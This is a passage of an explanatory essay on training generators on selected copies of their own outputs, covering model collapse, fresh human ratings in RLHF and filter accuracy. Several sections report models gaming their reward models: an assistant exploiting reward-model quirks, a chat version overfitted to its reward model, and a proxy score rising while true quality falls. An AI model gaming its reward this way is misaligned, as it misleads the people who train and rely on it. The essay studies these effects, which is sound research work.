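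Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify one reason why ordinary runs stall. The usual algorithm has the model attempt a problem several times and compares the reward for each attempt with the group average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as outputs with equal acceptance rates produce no gain in the story loop. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail eight attempts in a row more than 99% of the time. The problems that most need a new approach are therefore the least likely to produce a signal.

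Cai and colleagues got past this limit by using a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Their method also chose training problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that a small amount of well-targeted outside information can produce gains that many more rounds of self-generated attempts don't.

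*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what reinforcement learning changes. It tested a small model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Training raised pass@1 from 10.26% to 19.77% but barely changed pass@256, which went from 61.64% to 61.40%. This looks like concentration, but the researchers found no consistent gain on these problems when they sharpened the original model's probabilities using the power of 4 from the example above. On an easier set, across three models, sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the improvement from training.

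They then let the original model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These insertions made up only about 4% of the text, yet they recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% on its own. This is good evidence that the original model already had the ability, since the word carries no mathematical information. The later choices mattered more, though, and simple rules couldn't replace them. Forcing the original model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model checked its work, cut its accuracy to less than half.

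The combination of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone. It led the original model by nearly as much, but the margin of error for that lead included zero. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that training created new lines of reasoning, because no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model might write. It does suggest that training taught the model useful choices that its own pass@256 didn't reflect, and that the loss of variety hid part of the gain.

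These tests used fairly small models, and in nearly all of them a program could check the answers and nobody rated the outputs for quality. Checked answers are more reliable than human verdicts, so a loop that depends on raters should bring out hidden ability less efficiently. But right-or-wrong marking gives no signal when every attempt fails, whereas some stories in a mediocre batch are still better than others. If raters notice the difference, training on their choices can improve the generator a little, and if it generalises from those choices, the next batch may include stories the previous generator would almost never have written.

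## The case that training on a model's own outputs makes it worse

Some researchers predict that a generator trained on its own outputs will lose some of its existing abilities, not just fail to gain new ones. In the simplest case, nobody rates the outputs, and each model trains on both the good and bad ones from the model before it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) named the resulting decline model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion*. Models lose rare outputs in the early stage, and by the late stage their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often hardly vary.

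### How rare outputs disappear

Suppose one in every 1,000 of G0's stories is a ghost story set at sea, and G1 trains on 1,000 of G0's stories picked at random. The chance that none of them is a sea ghost story is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, if G1 copies its training set exactly, neither it nor any later generator will ever write one. If one or two get in, sea ghost stories face a similar risk in the next round. The chance that they have disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A kind of story that G0 writes ten times as often has about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

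A larger training set protects these stories, but there are always rarer ones that it doesn't protect. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the time before a model stops producing a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Shumailov and colleagues show that with exact copying and a fixed sample size, the loop always ends with a single output, repeated forever. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so a common output is more likely to remain than a rare one, regardless of quality.

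Random sampling can account for nearly all of the loss of rarer words in a simple language model. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) started with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from a book by Darwin or Melville and used models that predict each word from the previous two. After 12 generations without fresh text, about 20% of the rarer words remained for Darwin and 18% for Melville. A calculation based only on word frequencies and chance predicted both figures to within a percentage point.

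Neural networks add errors of their own. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) separate errors due to the limits of what a model can represent from errors due to imperfect training in the later version of their work, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. As an example of the first kind, a single normal curve fitted to two separate clusters produces many outputs in the gap between them, where there was no data. Nothing in the next model's training data marks these outputs as mistakes. Without other errors, this one would happen only once, because a normal curve can represent another normal curve perfectly. But combined with sampling and training errors, such mistakes can build up over generations.

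### A normal curve refitted to its own samples

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a model that consists of one normal curve. In each round, the model produces n samples, and the next model is the normal curve that makes those samples most probable. This way of fitting is called maximum likelihood. It sets the new mean to the sample average x̄ and the new variance to

σ̂² = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

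The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so this estimate tends to be too small. On average,

E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

The next round starts from the reduced variance and shrinks it again. After t rounds, the expected variance is

E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ₀²

With 100 samples a round, each round removes an average of 1%, and about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

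| Samples per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The typical run loses more variance than these averages suggest. With 100 samples a round, half of all runs have less than about 13% of their original variance left after 100 rounds, and a minority that keep much more raise the average to 37%. The centre of the curve also moves a little at random each round. By the time the curve has shrunk to a point, its centre has typically moved about one original standard deviation. The final model therefore behaves much like a single random output of G0, repeated.

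Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. With 100 samples a round, the typical run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 rounds, while a few runs in which the variance has grown keep the average at 100%. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) derive a similar result for a simple next-word model that trains on n of its own samples each round. The expected squared error in its probabilities rises towards n times its starting value.

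Sampling error alone reduces variance slowly compared with selection. In the earlier example, keeping the better half and refitting the curve left 36% of the variance after one round. With 100 samples per round, sampling error would take about 100 rounds to reduce it that far.

### Early experiments with flowers and text

The first experiments date from 2023 and used small models. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, trained an image model on 1,023 photographs of flowers. In each round, they doubled the training set by adding generated flowers, then trained a new model on it. Image quality visibly fell each time, and the fourth model couldn't produce a good flower, although one-eighth of its training images were still real.

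The decline was milder when Martínez and colleagues added half as many generated images in each round, and worse when they added twice as many. Training for twice as long didn't prevent it. They judged the images by eye and call the results preliminary because the dataset was small and the model simple. They didn't discard the bad flower images, but they suggest testing filtering by quality or diversity in the future.

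For text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. The researchers then had each model continue passages from the articles, and trained the next model on the continuations.

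When later models trained only on generated text, their perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. In one example, given a prompt about the design of English church towers, the original model continued with a passage about Revival architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Discouraging repetition made the models write less natural text, and their successors did even worse.

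These models still predicted real text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning, and the 2023 preprint reports only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models. One likely reason is that each generation started from Meta's original model rather than from its predecessor. Le repeated the experiment with ordinary random sampling, again starting each generation from the original model. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations, but 59% of the rarer words survived, compared with the 33% expected by chance alone. The original model apparently kept supplying words that had dropped out of the training text.

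Le also compared restarting each generation with continuing from the previous generation's model, using abstracts of scientific papers and 30% fresh text. The models that continued from their predecessors predicted rare words worse, and were still getting worse in the last generations. But continuing was better for learning a fixed set of invented facts, because each model added to what the previous one had learned. The choice of starting model could therefore affect both how fast successive models forget and how much they learn.

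Variety can also be measured by how many characters must change to turn one output into another. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) used this measure in loops of up to 50 generations. Variety fell faster when models generated a larger share of the training data.

### When the samples favour quality over variety

The experiments closest to human selection come from Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Model Autophagy Disorder, named after mad cow disease). The researchers point out that people usually pick a generator's best outputs by hand or use a setting that makes outputs look better but more alike. The experiments used such settings to test what happens when every generation trains on outputs with this bias.

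The number λ describes the strength of the bias. (It is unrelated to the λ that Ferbach and colleagues use for mixing reference data and curated outputs.) At λ = 1, the model samples from everything it has learned, in the learned proportions. Lower values keep the samples closer to the most typical outputs, and at λ = 0 the samples don't vary around those outputs at all.

Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality by precision and variety by recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Higher is better for both. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance between the generated and real images, for which lower is better.

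The first model in one series was trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and the first in another on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each later model was trained from scratch on the same number of images, all generated by its predecessor. When these images were sampled without bias, precision and recall both fell, and the distance between generated and real images grew. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces became more visible with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

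The researchers then set λ to 0.7 for the faces and 0.5 for the digits. Precision rose instead of falling, but recall fell faster than it had without bias, and the distance from the real images still grew. Individual images became more realistic, while the collection covered less and less of the original data.

The digits show this most clearly. In a run with λ = 0.8, they still looked like real digits after ten generations, but the model drew roughly one version of each and its recall was zero. All ten digits probably survived because the researchers told the model which digit to draw, but nothing preserved the different ways of writing each one. Ferbach and colleagues' run with classifier confidence as the reward showed a similar trade-off.

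The normal curve helps to explain why quality and variety move in opposite directions. λ multiplies the variance of the samples, so with λ = 0.7 the average variance falls to 17% of its starting value after five rounds, even if each round uses a huge number of samples. This narrowing preserves quality because sampling errors shift the centre of a narrower curve less. With 100 samples a round, the centre typically ends up only about 0.15 standard deviations from where it started, compared with about 1 in the unbiased calculation.

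Keeping all 60,000 real digits in every training set slowed these changes, but the trade-off remained. In simulations that added new real data each round, a stronger bias reduced how much generated data a model could use before that data did harm.

How far this applies to human raters depends on what they like. The bias in these experiments favours outputs typical of the model, but raters may prefer an unusual story. Their choices can therefore move the average towards better stories, which sampling close to the typical output can't do. Precision wouldn't detect that improvement, because it measures how closely outputs resemble real examples, not whether they are better. The MAD experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much human selection could raise quality. They are more relevant to variety, though they may understate the loss, because every generation still trained on 60,000 or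 70,000 images and raters who reject most outputs leave far fewer examples.

### What selection can and cannot repair

People who expect the loop to work can fairly object that in most of these experiments, nobody threw out the bad outputs. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues themselves blame the "indiscriminate" use of generated content. Any attentive rater would reject the list of jackrabbits, so the next model would not be trained on it. Selection can therefore stop errors from building up if raters can see them in a single output, but raters may miss the cross-hatched pattern while it is still faint.

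Human approval doesn't correct for kinds of output that are missing. A rater judges one story at a time, so they can't reject a batch for containing no ghost stories set at sea. The model could produce such stories again only by generalising from other ghost stories and other sea stories, and selection does nothing to ensure this.

Selection can even cause the loss of rare kinds of output, especially those that raters dislike. In the first section's run, raters read 10,000 stories and accepted 1,000. If one story in 1,000 is a sea ghost story, the full batch contains about ten, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 22,000. If raters accept these stories at the average rate of 10%, about one reaches the training set, and the chance that none does is 37%. That chance falls to 0.4% if raters like sea ghost stories and accept 55% of them, but rises to 90% if they dislike them and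 accept only 1%.

A discriminator can reduce this problem by filtering a much larger batch, such as a million stories. About 100 of the 100,000 accepted stories would be sea ghost stories, so losing them all by chance would be very unlikely. But the discriminator was trained on only about ten rated sea ghost stories. If the raters happened to reject all ten, it may learn to reject such stories in general and remove them from the larger batch too.

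Experiments with text filters also show that selection can speed up the loss of variety. When Le kept a random half of OPT-125m's outputs in each generation, 57% of the rarer words survived after ten generations, about the same as with no filter. When he kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% survived. In the simpler word-prediction models, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them, but the models predicted real text worse than with no filter because the filter also kept the errors around those words. Le didn't test filters based on human approval or a reward model, so his results apply to raters only to the extent that they prefer familiar writing.

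Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a more general result. They were mainly concerned with institutions such as hospitals, which may have only a small, unrepresentative set of real data for checking generated examples, but their model also covers choosing the preferred output from several. Each round keeps the samples nearest to a preferred target and fits the next normal curve to all the data collected so far, including the original data. The centre of the curve moves to the target, and its variance falls to zero.

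Without selection, the same accumulation would preserve about 98% of the variance on average with 100 samples a round, but it only delays the loss when samples are selected. For a curve already centred on the target, keeping the nearest half of the samples cuts the variance to 14% of its original value in one round if each curve is fitted only to the latest samples. The same drop takes about ten rounds with accumulation. The proof assumes that selection always favours samples closer to a single target, so it doesn't cover raters who want different things.

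## The case that fresh human ratings each round keep quality rising

Few of the collapse experiments involved human judges, and the proofs that quality rises assume a judge whose standard never changes. Companies that build chat assistants instead have people rate the newest model's outputs, update the discriminator with those ratings, train the next model against it, and repeat. The argument for fresh ratings is that quality can keep rising as long as people rate the latest outputs and can still tell which are better.

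Fresh ratings matter because G0's outputs contain few examples of the differences that later rounds depend on. In the earlier example, G0's stories were 90% poor, 9% good and 1% excellent. If raters compare 10,000 random pairs of these stories, only about 18 pairs will contain one good story and one excellent one. In 10,000 random pairs of G3's stories, about 4,300 will. A discriminator trained on the first set has almost no examples from which to learn the difference between good and excellent, and by the third round few other differences remain. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives much the same reason for collecting new ratings and calls the practice effective but expensive and slow.

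Comparing outputs is also easier for people than writing them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, argues that a model trained to imitate human answers can do no better than the most skilled writers and picks up the habits of the worst. Raters can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. If so, their judgement limits how good the outputs can get, and it may be much better than their writing.

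### Fresh ratings compared with old ones

The best controlled test dates from 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early chat assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. (The researchers collected harmfulness ratings separately.) The team then used these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

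Bai and colleagues wanted new ratings because they found that an assistant could learn to exploit quirks of a reward model trained on the existing ones. They split those ratings in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against the first. Initially the two reward models gave the assistant similar scores, but after about 150,000 training samples the first gave noticeably higher scores than the second. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of ratings for high-scoring replies, which the starting model seldom wrote.

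They collected helpfulness ratings in three stages:

- 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model
- 52,000 comparisons of replies that an early reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from assistants trained with reinforcement learning, which the team updated roughly once a week for about five weeks

In the last stage, each update added the new comparisons to all the old ones. The team then trained a new reward model and a new assistant, instead of continuing to train the previous assistant.

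Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the weekly ratings. But it had also learned from about 20% more comparisons, with better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test with two assistants trained with identical settings and equal numbers of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers preferred the second. Ratings of newer, better replies therefore improved the assistant more than the same number of ratings of old ones.

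That doesn't mean each of the five weeks helped. Only a third of the second assistant's ratings came from the weekly updates, and another third came from the best-of-16 stage. The raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think rater quality probably improved, which may explain some of the benefit.

As the replies improved, it also became harder to predict which one people would prefer, a sign of the levelling-off that harsimony forecast. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between the starting model's replies, 70% in the second stage and 67% in the third, where guessing would get 50%. Still, crowdworkers chose the assistant's replies over those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. This fits the argument in *Llama 2*, though Bai and colleagues advise caution because the comparison may not reflect real-world tasks.

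A much longer loop at Meta shows how quickly ratings go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and the team retrained its reward model as new rankings came in. The September 2024 reward model predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in that month's batch of saved conversations, but only 57.2% in October's. Adding October's rankings raised the October figure to 72.1%. For October conversations that the annotators held themselves, the update raised accuracy from 50.3%, no better than chance, to 64.4%.

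Nie and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two chat models from the same starting point. One was trained on conversations from users of the latest version, the other on conversations from users of earlier versions. In a live test, the first increased the team's measure of how regularly people used the product by 1.6% relative to the second, and increased activity among active users by 10.6%. This test changed the training conversations, not the ratings, but the principle is similar.

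### Gains from one round to the next

Fresh ratings can be better than stale ones without improving quality indefinitely. Only results from a series of rounds can show whether quality keeps rising, and few developers have published them.

Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model with human feedback. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between two replies to each, and Meta collected their choices weekly. For each prompt, the newest model wrote several answers, a reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the next version on it. This is close to the loop in the first section, except that the discriminator, here the reward model, ranks answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. Meta later added reinforcement learning after this step.

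*Llama 2* presents the gap between the best and the median answer as the possible gain from a round, which means selection can help only if the answers vary. Training changed how much randomness the model needed to produce that variation, so the team had to keep adjusting the randomness setting.

Meta's own reward models scored the Llama 2 chat model above OpenAI's ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. When GPT-4 judged, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons. Human evaluators gave it a smaller lead. On about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called 31.5% ties. The human and GPT-4 figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts differed. The evidence for a steady rise across versions comes from automatic judges.

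Meta had also gathered over 1.4 million comparisons by the end, and its reward models were still improving as it added more. Meta did not run a test like Anthropic's, which used equal amounts of data, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from fresh ratings and how much from having more of them.

The *CharacterFlywheel* series is longer and includes human judgements of successive versions. Before the public launch in July 2024, human evaluators compared each version from V2 to V7 with the one before. The new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, so each step was small. If the odds of winning multiply from one version to the next, as standard models of such comparisons assume, evaluators would prefer V7 to V2 about 56% of the time. In separate comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7, which implies that evaluators would prefer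 V7 to V2 about 58% of the time. The two estimates agree fairly well, and they show a real but modest improvement over five rounds.

After the launch, Nie and colleagues tested eight more versions on randomly chosen users for seven days each. "Breadth" is based on how many time periods in the test a user was active. "Depth" is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The table gives the change relative to the existing model, with approximate 95% margins of error, and the share of user prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher.

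| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model favours new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% |

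Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both. In four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains were larger than the margin of error. If each test used the previous version as its baseline and the effects lasted, the combined gains would be about 21% for breadth and 74% for depth. Seven days is too short to tell whether the effects lasted, since people may simply enjoy a change.

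The gains showed no sign of shrinking over these eight rounds. For both measures, the average change was slightly larger in the last four tests than in the first four. This is the best published evidence for the practitioners' view, although eight noisy results can't rule out a slow decline.

This evidence is about engagement, however, which isn't the same as quality. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the live tests measured how much people used the product. A character that answers every question with a cliffhanger might do well on both. Depth also leaves out people who didn't use the product at all, so if a new version drives away casual users, the average activity of those who remain can rise even though nobody is using it more.

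Some of the other measures reflect quality more directly. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that a language model judged to break a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

### Abilities that slipped between rounds

Some abilities got worse even as overall ratings rose. Up to the third version of the Llama 2 chat model, Meta chose training answers only from the previous version's samples. The third version was better overall, but it had more trouble writing rhyming lines than earlier versions. After that, the team also included the best samples from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* says that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the regression, but gives no figures. The team noticed the rhyming problem by reading outputs, not by measuring it.

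Meta had switched from replacement to accumulation, as the first section defines them. The episode resembles the disappearing ghost stories, because if the second version's selected answers contained few good rhymes, the third version had few to learn from.

A filter can also remove the hardest examples. When training later Llama 3 models, Meta used earlier versions to grade programming answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with full marks. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of answers to difficult prompts. The team reversed the drop by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

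The clearest setback in *CharacterFlywheel* was V12. The reward model scored V12's replies higher for 70.7% of user prompts, the largest share in the series, yet users who were active at all became less active. On conversations from internal testing, the share was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted V12 to the reward model, and decided to keep a new version's share below 65%, ideally around 60%.

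They write that V13 to V15 kept to this limit, but their own results put V14 at 68.1%. A high score is a poor warning by itself, because V14 gained the most breadth of any version and V11, at 66.5%, also did very well. V12 stands out more for the gap between its two scores. The same two scores were close together for V11 and about 11 points apart for V14.

Fresh ratings limited the damage, since users became more active again with V13. But the ratings could only correct what users were rating. Accuracy on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, fell from 70% for V8 to 55.8% for V14, while accuracy on a mathematics test rose slightly. Users presumably didn't ask fictional characters for much code, so training for engaging conversation would have done little to preserve that ability.

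### What else changed between rounds

Anthropic tested the loop in a controlled experiment that compared old ratings with new ones, but most published results don't come from controlled experiments. The companies mainly wanted better models, so they changed anything that might help, and the gains from ratings are mixed with the gains from other changes.

Image generation's contribution is the easiest to isolate. V9 of Meta's character model was the first to offer pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth over a text-only version, which is V9's entire gain. V10 could also send pictures without being asked, and they call this the main cause of its 2.1% gain. In another test, a different reinforcement learning algorithm produced a gain of about 1.5%.

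V14's large gain may have a similarly mundane explanation. Earlier versions often replied in English to people writing in other languages. Between V13 and V14, the share of replies in the right language rose from 58% to 92% for Spanish and from 45% to 90% for Hindi written in Latin letters. People have a good reason to come back the next day if they get answers in their own language. The loop helped to some extent, since the team found the problem in live conversations, but engineers had to diagnose the fault and collect examples aimed at it. Ordinary ratings might have taken much longer to fix it, especially as the reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts.

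Outside material entered these loops in other ways too. Annotators on the *CharacterFlywheel* project rewrote poor replies, and the training data included examples from the general-purpose Llama 3.1 models. Some of the candidate replies came from a model with 405 billion parameters, almost six times the size of the one in use. Training on a stronger model's outputs is different from training on a model's own outputs, as gwern argued about French. The starting model may also have changed. Nie and colleagues say they started from Llama 3.1, but V1 dates from March 2024, four months before Meta released it. The 8-point jump on a general-knowledge test between V2 and V3 also looks more like the result of a new starting model than of rating chat replies.

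Llama 3's training data came from so many sources that the contribution of human ratings is impossible to isolate. Meta ran six rounds, collecting new preference ratings and training examples in each. It trained the reward model on the ratings from all rounds, but relied mainly on the latest ones when training the generator directly on preferred and rejected answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, of the examples used to teach languages other than English, 2.4% came from human annotators, 44.2% came from existing language tasks, 34.6% were translated reasoning problems, and 18.8% were model outputs chosen through the kind of selection that the loop depends on.

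In the same report, Meta found that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers, without outside information, didn't help and could make it worse. The team then ran the generated programs, tested them, and let the model revise those that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. With these checks, several rounds of generating and training led to further improvement. The outside information came from running the code, though, and short stories have no equivalent test.

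The companies' loops also avoid much of the danger described in the previous section. Anthropic trained a new assistant for each update, using reward scores instead of imitating earlier assistants' best replies, and the starting model never went through the loop. Each version of Llama 2's chat model started again from the base model, and the *CharacterFlywheel* recipe also begins with a general-purpose Llama model. A flaw in one version could reach the next through selected outputs or the reward model, but the next version didn't inherit it directly. Success under these conditions is weak evidence against model collapse in a loop where G10 descends from G9 and has been trained on little except G9's accepted outputs.

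### What happens with few ratings

The Delft project on landscape images was a smaller and simpler trial, in which people selected the training pictures themselves, with no discriminator and no new features. Celebi produced nine retrained models by trying three lengths of training with each of the three training sets. When 49 crowdworkers chose among four images at a time, they picked the original model's images 20% of the time they appeared, and the retrained models' images between 23% and 28% of the time.

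All nine therefore beat the original, but Celebi didn't retrain a model on randomly chosen images, so some of the gain could come from extra training alone. The crowdworkers consistently favoured colourful coastlines in light blue tones and avoided plain brown land, so the retrained models may have produced more coasts instead of better pictures of each kind of landscape. Longer training didn't consistently raise ratings, but it reduced variety. With 500 training images, recall fell from 0.35 to 0.14 between the shortest and longest training. The project ran only one round, so it can't show whether a second set of ratings would have helped.

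The trial with the most rounds failed. Between November 2019 and January 2020, gwern ran 23 iterations of training and sampling with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to improve tunes written in a text notation. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the method, which was again reinforcement learning from human feedback, based on comparisons between pairs of tunes. New ratings were supposed to correct the reward model whenever the generator learned to produce bad tunes that the reward model scored highly.

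After about 7,400 ratings, gwern compared tunes from the tuned and original models without knowing which was which. The tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 11% of the time, so the test shows no improvement and no clear decline. The tuned model did seem to repeat itself less, but gwern thought a larger model, cleaner training data or stricter selection of finished tunes would have helped about as much.

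Fresh ratings were evidently not enough. gwern mainly suspected that there were too few of them, since earlier work by OpenAI had used up to 60,000 for some tasks. The 7,400 ratings come to about 320 per iteration, whereas Anthropic collected 22,000 in five weeks and already had 96,000 to build on. The settings may also have been wrong, and the software had at least one serious problem. It gave a fixed penalty score of −1 to any text without a full stop near the start, which included most tunes, until gwern found the rule and removed it.

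gwern's result may differ from the Delft result because the preference was harder to learn. Blue coasts and brown plains are easy to tell apart, and Celebi's model could copy the approved pictures directly. gwern's reward model had to learn what makes one tune better than another from a few thousand choices, then guide the generator as it produced many tunes that nobody had heard. It predicted the ratings poorly, and even with new ratings in every iteration, the generator easily found bad tunes that the reward model scored highly.

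## Whether the discriminator stays accurate as the generator changes

Every discriminator makes some mistakes, as gwern's reward model did, and they make up a larger share of the accepted set when good outputs are rare. Suppose a discriminator accepts 80% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, and 10% of G0's outputs are good. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 80 good ones and 45 bad ones, so 36% of the accepted set is bad. If half of a later generator's outputs are good, the same discriminator accepts 400 good ones and 25 bad ones, so only about 6% of the accepted set is bad.

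On these figures, the loop gets easier with each round, but only if the discriminator's error rates stay the same. If the discriminator passes 20% of the later generator's bad outputs instead of 5%, the accepted set is 20% bad. If it passes 45%, the accepted set is 36% bad, the same as with the earlier generator.

The error rate is likely to rise because the bad outputs in G1's training set are the ones that the discriminator wrongly passed, and G1 learns to write more of them. A frozen discriminator normally gives the same output the same verdict every time, so if G1 copies its training set exactly, the discriminator passes everything G1 writes, and G2's outputs are still 36% bad. If the mistakes were random, like those of the inconsistent raters in the earlier examples, a second round of filtering would cut the bad share to about 3%.

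Real generators also generalise, and nobody knows the discriminator's error rates on new kinds of output until people rate some of them.

### How accurate a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated when filtering can rescue a model that trains on generated data. In their theory, a generator attaches one of two labels to each example and gets a fraction p of them wrong. A filter keeps correctly labelled examples with probability φ and wrongly labelled ones with probability ψ, and a new model trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the result depends on a threshold:

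p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The new model is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate p is below the threshold p\*, and gets every label wrong if p is above it. The threshold is the error rate at which the filter keeps as many wrong labels as right ones. Without a filter, it is 0.5. With a filter that keeps 80% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones, it is 0.94, so the new model would still learn the right rule even if the generator were wrong nine times out of ten.

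The model in the theory learns a single rule from all its examples, so a majority of correct labels outweighs the wrong ones. A story generator instead learns to reproduce the whole mixture of stories in its training set, so if 36% of them are bad, it learns to write bad stories too.

Feng and colleagues also tested a generative model trained on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of small matrices. A computer can calculate these numbers exactly, so the researchers always knew which answers were right. The model came within 1% of the correct values about 20% of the time. They built filters that passed every right answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones, then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million accepted answers.

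Without a filter, the new model was worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much training data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator when p\* reached about 0.65, equivalent to a filter that accepts about 54% of wrong answers. Roughly two-thirds of the accepted answers would still be wrong at that point, so even a poor filter can prevent a decline. But these filters made their mistakes at random, which is an easier case because the wrong answers they accepted had no shared pattern for the next model to learn.

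In a second experiment, where the mistakes weren't random, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles and different judges chose which ones to use for further training. One judge, a Llama 3 model, wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but chose no better than random selection. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better, and training on those summaries produced a model that beat the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to choose summaries that were easy to learn from, and that Llama 3's judgements were less closely related to Llama 2's outputs. A discriminator's accuracy therefore depends on which generator it is judging, and changing either model can reduce it.

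### When the score rises and quality falls

In the classic experiment on overoptimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy. They replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, and then optimised a language model to score well with one of the smaller models.

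They pushed in two ways: best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas describe the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

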